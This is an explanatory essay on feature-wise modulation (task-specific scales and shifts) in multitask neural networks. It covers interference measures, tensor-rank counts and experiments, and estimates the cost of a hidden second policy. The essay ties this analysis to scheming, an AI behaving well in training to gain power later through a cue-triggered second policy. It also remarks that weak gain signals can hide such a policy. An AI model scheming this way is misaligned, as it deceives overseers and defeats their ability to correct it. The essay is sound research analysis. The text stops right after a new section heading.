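# Feature-wise modulation by task embeddings in multitask networks: how much interference remains, and what a second policy would cost

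## What is feature-wise modulation, and how is interference measured?

Multitask learning means training one neural network to do several tasks, such as labeling the objects in a photograph, estimating how far away each point is, and tracing the edges. A separate network for each task would also work, but this multiplies the storage, and the networks can't share what the tasks have in common. Feature-wise modulation is one of the most lightweight ways to use a single network instead. Almost every weight stays the same for all tasks, and a short list of numbers, different for each task, turns the network's internal signals up or down. Sharing a network may cause interference, which means that a task comes out worse than it would have in a network of its own.

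How much a network gives up to hold a second behaviour bears on an argument about scheming, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Such a system would have a second policy, a different rule of behaviour that is stored in the same weights and becomes active only under certain conditions. Some people expect training to remove a hidden policy because the parameters and computation it uses would be more useful elsewhere. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) contains the main premise, that an algorithm with fewer parameters frees the rest for other uses. It also says that a schemer's extra reasoning might need extra parameters, though Carlsmith thinks the parameter savings from one goal rather than another are probably tiny. Researchers have measured what multitask networks give up to hold a second behaviour, at least when training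 covers both behaviours and an outside signal selects between them.

### Layers, features and heads

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of weights, adds a constant to each result, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each of the layer's outputs is called a feature. In a fully connected layer, a feature is a single number, also called a hidden unit. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, a feature is a channel, which is a set of numbers, one per image position, all computed with the same small filter. One channel might respond to vertical edges and another to fur. Features change with the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

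The standard multitask design has a shared encoder and several task heads. In the notation of Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, the encoder turns an input $x$ into features $h = f_\theta(x)$, and the head for task $k$ turns those features into a prediction $\hat{y}_k = g_{\phi_k}(h)$. The parameters $\theta$ are the shared weights. Each head has its own $\phi_k$, often just a layer or two. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the task losses, which *CRLoMTL* (2026) writes as

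$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t L_t(f(x;\theta)).$$

Interference is possible because the same $\theta$ appears in every term.

If only the output heads are task-specific, the encoder computes the same features for every task. The alternative is to let a task cue, which is any signal that indicates the current task, change what the encoder computes. The model then has the form $f_\theta(y \mid x, z_i)$, where $z_i$ is an encoding of task $i$. Feature-wise modulation is a very restricted way to use $z_i$.

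### Scales and shifts

The general form is FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, introduced for answering questions about pictures. For each feature $F_c$ and conditioning input $z$, a FiLM layer computes

$$\text{FiLM}(F_c) = \gamma_c(z)\,F_c + \beta_c(z).$$

The scale $\gamma_c$ and the shift $\beta_c$ are single numbers, and in a convolutional network they apply at every position in the channel. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ the feature passes through unchanged. A scale of zero switches it off, and a negative scale flips its sign. A strongly negative shift just before a ReLU sets all but the largest activations to zero.

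A task embedding is a vector of perhaps 16 numbers, stored as one row of a table. If "estimate depth" is third on the list of tasks, the label 3 selects the third row. The FiLM generator, a learned function that is often one linear layer, maps this vector to a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for every feature in every modulated layer. The embedding table, the generator and the shared weights all train together on the same loss. Perez and colleagues conditioned their network on an English question instead of a task label. A recurrent network encoded the question, its final state served as the embedding, and a linear map turned that into scales and shifts for four blocks of 128 channels each, or 1,024 numbers per question. The question affected the part of the network that processed the image only through these numbers.

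A network can skip the intermediate vector and store one set of scales and shifts per task. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), a survey of feature-wise modulation, describes an image-stylisation network that stores one set per painting style. It also suggests treating the full list of scales and shifts as a representation of the task, since the list contains everything the modulated network receives about the task.

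Several older techniques turn out to be special cases. A normalization layer subtracts a mean from each feature, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift:

$$\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Ordinarily, every input gets the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In conditional normalization, they depend on a task or a style. The batch version computes the mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples, the instance version over a single channel of a single image, and the layer version over all the features of one example. Perez and colleagues found that the scale and shift need not come directly after a normalization step, so FiLM can be used as a separate method.

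A gate is a scale confined between 0 and 1. In *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization*, Suteu and Serban (2025) drop the shift and pass each task's scale through a sigmoid function, which keeps it in this range. A gate can weaken or remove a feature but cannot amplify it or reverse its sign, though later weights can make up for some of these limits.

Another common trick is to append the task embedding to a layer's input. This looks more general than FiLM but is in fact weaker. Split the layer's weight matrix into the columns that multiply $x$ and the columns that multiply $z$:

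$$W\begin{bmatrix}x\\z\end{bmatrix} = W_x x + W_z z.$$

The second term does not depend on $x$, so for a given task it adds a constant to each feature. Appending the embedding is therefore equivalent to FiLM with every $\gamma$ fixed at 1. The same holds for convolutions, apart from small effects at the image border.

The conditioning signal can also come from inside the network. *Feature-wise transformations* uses the term "self-conditioned" for models whose own activations feed the generator. Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, a common component of image classifiers, work this way. They average each channel over the image and compute a gate for every channel from those averages. Standard components are therefore enough for a model to condition on a cue it produces itself, but this doesn't establish whether training would build a second policy around such a cue.

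### The parameter count

A convolutional layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3×3 filters has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights. Modulating that layer for one task takes one scale and one shift per output channel, 512 numbers in total, or 0.087% of the number of weights. Ten tasks would need 5,120 numbers, compared with about 5.9 million for ten separate copies of the layer.

A generator that maps a 16-number embedding linearly to 512 scales and shifts has 8,192 weights, about 1.4% of the number in the layer. This fraction is larger for layers with fewer input channels or smaller filters. All tasks share the generator, so each new task adds only its own 16 numbers. According to Suteu and Serban, normalization layers typically hold less than 0.5% of a whole model's parameters.

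Modulation itself adds little computation, with one multiplication and one addition per activation, against 2,304 multiplications for the convolution that produced it. But once an early layer has different scales for different tasks, all later activations differ too, so the tasks can no longer share a single pass through the encoder. In one of Suteu and Serban's comparisons, on NYUv2 indoor scenes, the modulated network had the same number of parameters as a fully shared one but needed 1.69 times the operations to produce all three outputs for an image. A system that performs only one task at a time avoids these extra operations. This includes an agent that follows one policy at a time, so the 512 numbers better indicate what switching to a second policy requires, though they don't account for any features that the second policy needs and the first does not.

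### Where interference comes from

Interference, also called negative transfer, is the loss in performance on one task caused by sharing weights with other tasks. It has at least three sources, and adding parameters removes only some of them.

The simplest source of interference is a shortage of features. Wu and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on pairs of toy tasks, varying the number of hidden units from 1 to 20 and repeating every setting with 100 random seeds. With only two units, the network fitted the training data for the two easier tasks perfectly. The two harder tasks reached 88% and 86% accuracy with three units, 98% with four, and 100% after rounding with five. With three units, one of the hard tasks reached 95% when paired with an easy task but 86% when paired with the other hard one. The width was the same, so the nine-point difference comes from the partner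 task. These unit counts don't carry over to a large network, but the pattern may, with real losses below some width and almost none a few units above it.

Gradient conflict arises during training, and it can occur even when the network has enough capacity for every task. The gradient of a task's loss is a vector with one entry per shared weight, and each training step moves the weights a small distance against the sum of the tasks' gradients. Suppose a network has two shared weights, and task A has gradient (3, 0) while task B has gradient (−1, 1), so the angle between them is 135 degrees. The sum is (2, 1), and to a first approximation, a step of size $\eta$ against it lowers A's loss by $6\eta$ and raises B's by $\eta$. If A's gradient were (1, 0) instead, the angle would be the same but neither task would get worse, because the sum would be (0, 1) and the step would lower B's loss by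 $\eta$ and leave A's unchanged.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point in general terms. Conflicting gradients do harm when one is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves steeply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and because of the curvature, the dominant task improves less and the other worsens more than their gradients would predict. Conflict alone is harmless because the average of the gradients still points downhill for the combined loss.

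Incompatible targets are a third source of interference. Two tasks may require different outputs for the same input. If they share output units and the network receives no task cue, extra width doesn't help. With targets of +1 and −1 and a squared-error loss, the best available answer is 0, which is wrong for both. Either separate heads or a task cue removes this problem. In perception tasks, a milder version occurs further inside the network. *Attentive Single-Tasking of Multiple Tasks* (Maninis, Radosavovic and Kokkinos, 2019) gives the example that a system that counts people should discard their exact posture, while one that estimates pose needs it. A second policy is the extreme case, because it must respond differently to the same observation, which is impossible without a cue.

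Modulation affects these sources of interference unequally. A task cue resolves incompatible targets if the rest of the network can turn it into the right outputs. Modulation also affects gradient conflict because, by the chain rule, the gradient that reaches feature $F_c$ is the scale $\gamma_c$ times the gradient at the FiLM layer's output. Maninis and colleagues illustrate this with scales of exactly 0 or 1. If task A has a scale of 0 on a channel, A doesn't use that channel and sends it no gradient, so task B can train it without interference from A. But such masks only divide the existing features, and two tasks with disjoint masks are in effect two narrower networks. Reducing conflict this way may therefore worsen the shortage of features.

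### Measuring it

The usual measure of conflict is the cosine similarity of two tasks' gradients on the shared weights,

$$\cos\phi_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{g}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{g}_j\rVert},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Yu and colleagues call two gradients conflicting when it is negative. The conflict rate is the share of training steps at which that happens. In a fully shared network on the NYUv2 tasks, early in training, Suteu and Serban found cosines spread almost evenly over the whole range, so that about half of all updates conflicted. When each task had its own gated normalization, the values gathered tightly around zero.

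This result favors modulation, but gradient cosines are weak evidence about performance. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting gradient pairs over each pass through the training data and found that the presence or absence of conflict did not correlate well with how the networks performed. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), joint training harmed predictions of hardness even though the average cosine between the hardness and resistivity gradients was −0.0002. A cosine near zero does not show that the tasks are compatible, since two random directions in a space of a million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in size.

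*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows that the two gradients have to come from the same examples for the measure to work. On a chemical dataset in which every molecule had labels for all tasks, gradient similarity had a correlation of 0.94 with the tasks' empirical relatedness. The agreement weakened as the molecules were split into increasingly separate sets, because the gradients increasingly reflected differences between the molecules. This makes the measure hard to apply to a policy that is active only under a rare cue, since its gradients come from different inputs almost by definition.

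For the damage itself the standard figure is $\Delta_m$, the average relative change against single-task baselines, that is, separate networks trained on one task each:

$$\Delta_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (-1)^{l_t}\,\frac{M_{m,t}-M_{b,t}}{M_{b,t}}.$$

Here $M_{m,t}$ is the multitask network's score on task $t$, $M_{b,t}$ is the baseline's, and $l_t$ is 1 if a lower score is better and 0 otherwise. A positive result means an improvement. But Maninis and colleagues report $\Delta_m$ as a drop, so a shared network listed at 6.62 in their tables is 6.62% worse than its baselines. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) also treats $\Delta_m$ as a drop.

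An average can hide a large loss on one task. Suteu and Serban's fully shared network on NYUv2, trained from scratch, raised the score for labelling objects from 41.45 to 42.17, a gain of 1.7%. Its depth error fell from 0.580 to 0.502, an improvement of 13.4%. But its error on surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, rose from 23.80 to 26.63, which is 11.9% worse. The three changes average about +1.1%, so by $\Delta_m$ sharing did no harm, despite the loss on surface normals. The per-task figures therefore matter more than the mean for judging what one policy loses by sharing a network with another.

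The single-task baseline must be trained and tuned as carefully as the multitask network, because a poorly tuned baseline would make sharing look harmless. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey of vision networks that make a prediction for every pixel, uses fully converged single-task networks with the same backbone as baselines and tunes every model by grid search.

Even when the single-task baseline is well tuned, it is unclear how large it should be, and the choice changes the result. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained a fairly small network on five vision tasks at once. Its total loss was 19.00% worse than that of five single-task networks of the same size, but the same network was 0.34% better than five smaller ones that together matched its total computation. With four tasks,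 the figures were 10.69% worse and 4.86% better. The computation was matched in multiplications rather than parameters, but both grow with the product of input and output channels, so matching one nearly matches the other. Cutting the computation to a fifth leaves each encoder layer with about 45% of its channels.

Equal total size is the right comparison for an engineer with a fixed budget choosing between one pooled network and several small ones. The cost argument about scheming needs equal width, because the model's size is given and the question is how much the first policy loses when a second one shares its weights. The small network's 19% is large on that comparison, but it comes from a setting where features were probably scarce. When Standley and colleagues repeated their experiments on pairs of tasks with a larger network, the average result against half-size single-task networks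 went from 1.15% worse to 13.54% better, though gains in edge detection account for much of that. The correlation across pairs between the two network sizes was only 0.08, so knowing which tasks harmed each other in the small network gave almost no indication of which would do so in the larger one.

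## What can a scale and a shift per feature make a shared network do?

Scales and shifts for ten tasks take up less than 1% as much space as the convolutional layer they modulate. How different those tasks can be depends mostly on the weights they share. A handful of scales can switch between very different behaviours if the features were trained for all the tasks together, but can do much less if the features were already fixed when a new task arrived. This difference can be worked out exactly for networks without ReLUs, because the problem reduces to linear algebra.

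### Two linear layers

Take two layers with no nonlinear function between them. The first computes $R$ features from an input $x$ of $d$ numbers, and feature $r$ is the weighted sum $v_r^\top x$. Task $t$ multiplies this feature by a scale $\gamma_{t,r}$, which neuroscientists call a gain. The second layer then passes the result to the $d$ outputs with weights $u_r$. For task $t$ the whole network multiplies its input by the matrix

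$$M_t = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \gamma_{t,r}\, u_r v_r^\top.$$

Every task uses the same matrices $u_r v_r^\top$, and only their coefficients differ between tasks. Shifts don't affect the matrices or the coefficients, because in a linear network they only add a constant to the output.

Suppose the tasks require particular matrices $M_1, \dots, M_T$. Stacked together, they form a $d \times d \times T$ tensor, which the formula above expresses as a sum of $R$ rank-one terms. The smallest $R$ that works, called the tensor rank, is the number of features the network needs to represent all the tasks exactly. A single matrix usually needs $d$ features, so $T$ tasks with separate features would usually need $Td$.

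The smallest interesting case has two inputs and two outputs. The first task returns $(x_1, x_2)$ unchanged, and the second swaps them to give $(x_2, x_1)$. The network can use the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ as features. A swap leaves the sum alone and reverses the sign of the difference, so the gains are $(1, 1)$ for the identity and $(1, -1)$ for the swap. The second task needs no features beyond the two the first already requires. It does need a negative gain, which trained FiLM networks also use. With a gate confined between 0 and 1, the network would need a third feature, a second copy of the difference with opposite output weights.

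Replace the swap with a 90° rotation, which sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(-x_2, x_1)$, and two features are no longer enough. With two features and the identity as one of the tasks, each $u_r$ has to be a direction that the other task only stretches, shrinks or reverses. A 90° rotation turns every direction, so no such $u_r$ exists. Three features work:

| Feature | Output weights | Gain for the identity | Gain for the rotation |
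|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | −1 |
| $x_2$ | $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 1 |

The same three features can produce a rotation by any angle $\theta$, with gains $\cos\theta - \sin\theta$, $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. They are enough for infinitely many tasks because every rotation is a linear combination of the same two matrices. The width a network needs depends on how varied its tasks are, and the number of tasks only sets an upper limit on that variety.

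*Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2016) gives the same criterion. Two features are enough for a pair of 2×2 matrices when $M_2 M_1^{-1}$ has two real eigenvalues, and so two directions it only rescales. For random matrices with normally distributed entries, this happens with probability $\pi/4$, or about 79%, and the remaining pairs need three features. *Rank probabilities for real random $N\times N\times 2$ tensors* (Bergqvist and Forrester, 2011) extends this to larger matrices. A random pair of $d \times d$ matrices needs either $d$ or $d+1$ features, and the chance that $d$ are enough falls from 50% at $d=3$ to 11% at $d=5$ and about 0.05% at $d=9$. Two random maps on 256 numbers therefore almost certainly need 257 features, compared with 512 if each map had its own.

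One extra feature is always enough, however many directions the second map rotates. In the table above, the third feature is off for the identity and on for the rotation, so it corrects the second map without changing the first. The correction leaves a matrix that multiplies $x_1$ by −1 and $x_2$ by 1, which the other two features can compute. The same method works at any size because, for almost every matrix, a single correction of the form $uv^\top$ can move all $d$ eigenvalues to distinct real values. Control engineers use this fact to stabilise a machine through a single feedback signal.

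A second behaviour requires only one extra feature, partly because the network is linear. Two linear layers of width $d$ contain $2d^2$ weights but compute a matrix with only $d^2$ entries. The first task leaves the other $d^2$ degrees of freedom unused, because the second layer can undo any invertible mixing of the features, and the second task uses them. With a ReLU between the layers, mixing the features generally changes what the network computes, and the only changes that are always harmless are reordering the features and rescaling them by positive factors. One extra feature would therefore probably not be enough in ordinary layers.

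Even in linear networks a third unrelated task costs more. Each feature contributes $2d + T - 2$ free numbers once its redundant rescalings are removed, while $T$ arbitrary matrices have $Td^2$ entries. Almost every set of $T$ matrices therefore needs at least

$$R \ge \frac{Td^2}{2d + T - 2}$$

features. For $d = 256$ this gives 384 features for three tasks and 1,261 for ten, where separate features would come to 768 and 2,560. Sharing saves at most about half as long as the tasks are unrelated and far fewer than $d$. At the other extreme, $d^2$ features are enough for any number of tasks, since the network can devote one feature to each entry of the matrix and let the gains fill in the values. Between these limits the exact number is often unknown. According to *Typical ranks of random order-three tensors* (2024), it is still an open problem which shapes of block have more than one typical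 rank.

These counts are for unrelated tasks. If the second map differs from the first by a matrix of rank $k$, $k$ extra features are enough, because the network can keep the first map's features at a gain of 1 and switch on the $k$ new ones for the second task. A second policy that agrees with the first almost everywhere might be such a case.

### Features trained for both tasks and features frozen after the first

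These counts all assume that the features suit both tasks. Suppose instead that we train the network on the identity alone, freeze $u_r$ and $v_r$, and adjust only the gains for a second task. The network can then produce only weighted sums of $R$ fixed matrices. With $R = d$, these sums form a $d$-dimensional subspace of the $d^2$-dimensional space of matrices. On average, this subspace captures $1/d$ of a random target's squared norm, which is 0.4% for $d = 256$.

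Whether feature-wise modulation can produce a particular second task can depend on how the network computes the first. Suppose two networks of the same width both compute the identity on $(x_1, x_2)$. If the first uses the sum and the difference as its features, flipping the sign of the difference's gain swaps the coordinates. If the second uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ themselves, gains can only rescale each coordinate separately, and the closest they can get to a swap is to output zero.

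When the shared weights are frozen and each task adjusts only its own gains, training on one task can't damage another. The network may still fit the new task badly, so zero interference doesn't mean it can learn a second behaviour well. If all the tasks train the shared weights together, the network can find features like the sum and difference, but every update for one task can then disturb the others.

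### Small changes in gain

A network can hold two behaviours by giving each its own set of features and silencing the set not in use. Modulation in brains is usually weaker than this. Salinas (2004), in *Context-dependent selection of visuomotor maps*, asked whether partial changes in gain could also let a network hold two behaviours.

The main example is a task used with monkeys. A spot appears to the left or right, and the animal must look either at the spot or at its mirror-image position, depending on the colour of a second spot at the centre. In the model, 60 units respond to the first spot's position, the context multiplies each unit's response by a gain, and 25 output units take weighted sums of the results. Half of the 60 units respond more strongly in one context and half in the other. If each half is silent in its weaker context, the network consists of two separate maps that never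 interfere.

Salinas proved that partial modulation can produce exactly the same average outputs with different output weights if the gains of units with similar responses to the stimulus are linearly independent across contexts. This means that the table of gains, with one row per unit and one column per context, must have an inverse. Two units meet this condition if their gains are 1 and 0.9 in one context and 0.9 and 1 in the other, but not if both have a gain of 1 in the first context and 0.9 in the second, because changing the context then scales both responses equally.

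The equivalence shows that small changes in gain can produce large changes in behaviour, so a weak task signal inside a network is poor evidence that the network has only one policy. It doesn't reduce the number of features needed, because Salinas's construction has one group of units per context, just as a network with complete switching would.

Weak modulation does make the output more sensitive to noise. Take two units that respond equally to the stimulus, with gains $(1, g)$ in the first context and $(g, 1)$ in the second, and suppose the output should be $+1$ in the first and $-1$ in the second. The output weights must satisfy

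$$w_1 + g w_2 = 1, \qquad g w_1 + w_2 = -1,$$

so $w_1 = 1/(1-g)$ and $w_2 = -1/(1-g)$. If each unit also carries independent noise of size $\sigma$, added after the gain, the noise in the output has size

$$\sigma\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{1-g}.$$

That is $1.4\sigma$ with complete switching ($g=0$), $2.8\sigma$ at $g = 0.5$ and $14\sigma$ at $g = 0.9$. The output subtracts two nearly equal signals, which cancels most of the signal but not the noise.

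If the output should be $+1$ in both contexts, both weights are $1/(1+g)$ and the noise is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/(1+g)$, which gets smaller as the modulation gets weaker. The $1/(1-g)$ penalty applies only to the part of the behaviour that differs between contexts. For the part that is the same, leaving all the units on and averaging them works better.

In Salinas's simulations of the eye-movement task, the error was about twice as large as with complete switching once the minimum gain exceeded roughly 0.6. Adding units can compensate for this. In a related task with five contexts, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of units, so halving it takes about four times as many units. Deleting a random quarter of the connections made the results worse but did not destroy them.

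Artificial networks lack the noise of biological neurons, but rounding, dropout and imperfectly learned features introduce errors that large output weights can magnify. The same problem affects the tensor-rank counts. Consider the identity and a shear, which sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1 + x_2, x_2)$. Computing both exactly takes three features, since the shear has only one direction that it rescales. Two features, $x_1 - x_2/\varepsilon$ and $x_2/\varepsilon$, can come as close as one likes. Their gains are $(1, 1)$ for the identity and $(1, 1+\varepsilon)$ for the shear. The first feature has output weights $(1, 0)$ and the second has $(1, \varepsilon)$, and the only error is an excess of $\varepsilon x_2$ in the shear's second output. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the features are about a hundred times larger than the output and almost cancel, so a 1% error in either one can be as large as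 the output. *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* says that such blocks, which fewer pieces can approximate but not match, do come up in practice. A network can thus use one fewer feature if the others are more precise, but one can't tell from the width alone that it has done so.

### Random features with ReLUs

For ReLU networks, the strongest theoretical results are about frozen, untrained features. Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* that a fully connected ReLU network with random weights can reproduce any target network of width $d$ exactly when only its scales and shifts are changed. The result assumes that the inputs and the target's weights are bounded, and that the random network has twice as many layers as the target, with every other layer $d^2$ features wide.

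The proof largely removes the ReLUs. To copy one layer of the target, Giannou and colleagues use two random layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. They first set the shifts so high that every ReLU receives a positive input and passes it on unchanged, and they cancel the surplus in the next layer. What remains is the linear problem from before,

$$W_2\,\Gamma\,W_1 = W^*,$$

where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of scales and $W^*$ is the target layer. This amounts to $d^2$ equations in $d^2$ unknown scales, and with random weights a unique solution exists with probability 1.

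In the worst case, copying a layer of 65,536 weights ($d = 256$) with this construction takes 65,536 frozen features and about 33.6 million frozen weights. It also takes one scale for each copied weight, so the full set of scales and shifts for a second behaviour would be about as large as a second network, which defeats the purpose of modulation. If $W^*$ has rank $k$, a width of $dk$ is enough. Giannou and colleagues show that skip connections allow a narrower, deeper network, though the total number of weights stays on the order of $d^3$ per target layer. They also show that many of the random weights can be set to zero, which reduces the total to roughly $d^{2.5}$.

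All of this describes what well-chosen scales could do, but Giannou and colleagues say that their results may not apply to gradient-based training, which real networks use. An earlier experiment gives some idea of what gradient training achieves. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze all the weights of image classifiers at their random starting values and trained only the scales and shifts in the batch-normalization layers. These made up at most 0.64% of the parameters.

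On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy in this way, compared with 93.3% when all of its weights were trained and 10% for guessing. Accuracy rose with more random features, from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866. Making the 14-layer network 32 times wider raised its accuracy to 73%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the right class was among the best network's top five guesses 32% of the time. Training the final output layer as well raised this to 57%, while training only the output layer of a 200-layer network gave 2.7%.

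Frankle and colleagues also tested whether the position of these parameters mattered or only their number, by training two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of the scale and shift. Accuracy was 17 to 21 points lower on CIFAR-10 and never exceeded 4% on ImageNet. Matching the accuracy of the scale and shift took between 8 and 16 randomly chosen weights per channel. A parameter that acts on a whole feature therefore has much more influence than a weight on one of its inputs.

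Much of that influence seems to come from turning features off. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the scales were within 0.01 of zero after training, compared with 4% when all the weights were trained, and setting such scales to exactly zero did not affect accuracy. A quarter of the scales were negative, compared with about 5% under full training. Training selected and reversed random features because it couldn't improve them.

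These experiments used random features for one task, but a shared network has to handle several. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, tested seven tasks on the same frozen random weights, training only the shifts. Their network had one hidden layer of 32,000 units, and each task had its own set of 32,000 shifts, one per unit. Each task was to classify small grey images into ten classes, and the images included handwritten digits, clothing and characters from several scripts. Accuracy was close to that of a network of the same size trained in full on each task, which had about 25 million trainable weights, and was clearly worse only on a set of Japanese characters.

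One set of weights can thus serve seven tasks without interference, but the layer was extremely wide for tasks this easy. A fully trained network with 32,000 parameters would have only about 40 hidden units, so seven such networks would have about 280 in total. Williams and colleagues compared training only the shifts with training the full network on the clothing images, at equal numbers of trained parameters. Training only the shifts did better at very small sizes and slightly worse at large ones. Random features reduce what each task has to store but require a wider layer.

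Williams and colleagues also proved that shifts alone are enough in principle. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, a sufficiently wide ReLU layer with random weights can, with high probability, approximate the function to within that tolerance if its shifts are set correctly. They argue that a small trained network could approximate the function, and that a huge random layer will contain close copies of all of that network's units by chance. Very negative shifts switch off the other units. The required widths are enormous, and Williams and colleagues describe the theorem as an existence result that gives no useful information about scaling.

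The trained shifts adjusted many units without switching them off. On handwritten digits with 10,000 hidden units, Williams and colleagues compared learned shifts with learned masks, which can only keep or delete a unit. The shifts reached 93.4% accuracy and the masks 91.9%. The masks kept about 4,500 units, while with shifts more than 6,000 units still varied appreciably with the input. In the seven-task network, some groups of units were active mainly for one task and others for nearly all of them, so the tasks shared only part of the layer.

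### Multiplying and adding

That shifts can do so much is surprising, because adding a task signal is weaker than multiplying by one. Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, compared the two directly. For an input $x$ and a task signal $z$, their multiplicative layer computes

$$f(x, z) = z^\top \mathbf{W} x + z^\top U + V x + b,$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ is a three-dimensional block of weights. The task signal in effect generates a whole new weight matrix for $x$. FiLM is the cheap version, in which the generated matrix is diagonal. With 256 features and a 16-number embedding, the full block has about a million weights, 128 times as many as a FiLM generator.

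Jayakumar and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with multiplicative layers can represent every function that ordinary ReLU networks can, plus others. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) explains why. An ordinary ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, but the product of two continuous variables is curved everywhere. Flat pieces can approximate a curved surface but can't match it exactly over a whole region.

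For a finite list of tasks this gap disappears, because the task signal takes only a few values and there is no continuous region to cover. Let $c$ be 1 if a task is active and 0 if it is not, and suppose $x$ always lies between $-K$ and $K$. Then

$$c\,x = \text{ReLU}\big(x - K(1-c)\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(-x - K(1-c)\big).$$

When $c = 1$ the two terms combine to give $x$, and when $c = 0$ the shift pushes both below zero, so the ReLUs output zero. Two ReLU units with a shift can therefore act as an exact switch, and four can reverse a sign. A scale does either job with a single feature. A yes-or-no cue thus doesn't require multiplication, but a network without it needs a few times as many units where the behaviours diverge.

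Salinas tested something similar in the five-context task, where the target positions ranged from −15 to 15. The typical error was 0.60 when the context multiplied each unit's response. When the context was added instead, and the output units still took weighted sums, the error rose to 6.3 and the network failed completely. But when the sum went through a ReLU before reaching the outputs, the error was 0.50. A shift needs a nonlinear function after it, and with one it worked as well as multiplication.

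The remaining argument for multiplication is about size and ease of learning. Jayakumar and colleagues measured how many parameters networks needed to learn simple functions of two inputs to within a fixed error. For gating and dot products, the number seemed to grow exponentially with the input dimension in a network with a single ordinary layer, but only quadratically in a multiplicative one. The ordinary network needed fewer parameters for plain addition. The exponential growth was observed in shallow networks and does not prove a lower limit, since deeper ReLU networks can approximate products much more efficiently. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (2020) similarly argues that being able to represent a larger class of functions does not guarantee a clear advantage.

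Jayakumar and colleagues then trained networks on many small regression tasks, each with a straight line or a sine wave as its target. A network with a multiplicative task layer did better than both a network with a separate output head per task and one that received the task's label as an extra input, and the difference grew with the number of tasks. They also trained a game-playing agent on 30 three-dimensional levels involving navigation, memory and laser tag. Separate output heads for each level worked better than fully shared ones, and multiplicative output layers driven by a task embedding worked better still. They argue that separate heads prevent interference but also stop tasks from learning from one another, whereas a multiplicative layer can prevent interference and still allow that learning. These gains came from the full weight-generating layer, so they can't be credited to a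 single scale and shift per feature.

### From existence to training

Existence proofs guarantee that suitable gains or shifts exist, but training may still fail to find them. Williams and colleagues trained only the shifts in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at every step, and left the weights random. One such network took about 10,000 passes through the training data to learn to steer a simulated arm to six targets, compared with about 1,000 for a fully trained network with the same number of trainable parameters. On another task, generating a regular oscillation, training the shifts failed whenever the random recurrent weights were too small on average, whereas fully trained networks were not sensitive to the starting size of their weights. The theorem holds even with small random weights because a wide enough layer will contain the units it needs, but at a fixed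 width, small weights can prevent learning.

Exact reproduction is also a stricter standard than most behaviour requires. An agent that picks one of ten actions only needs to give the right action the highest score, so many different matrices would produce the same policy. Giannou and colleagues acknowledge that they need $d^2$ scales because they insist on an exact copy, and they leave networks moderately wider than the target to future work. An acceptable second policy could need far fewer features than an exact one. No theorem here establishes how many fewer, and counting how many tasks small trained networks can hold gives better evidence.

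The proofs also do not cover a network trained for one purpose, which is the case closest to a trained AI system. They cover random features, and the tensor-rank counts cover features chosen for every task at once. Giannou and colleagues list adjusting a trained network through its normalization layers as an open problem. Trained features are likely to be more useful than random ones for a related task, but the swap example shows that two networks with identical behaviour can differ completely in what their gains can make them compute. The timing of a second policy therefore matters. If it develops while the shared weights are still changing, training can shape features that serve both policies, and the linear results suggest that the extra width could be small. If it has to be built from a finished network's features by changing only the gains, there may be no setting of the gains that produces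 it.

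## How many tasks can a small network hold when only its gains and biases change?

Researchers have counted how many tasks a network can hold by training small networks of different widths on tens or hundreds of simple tasks. In much of this work, they use terms from neuroscience, calling the scales gains and the shifts biases.

### Five hundred detection tasks

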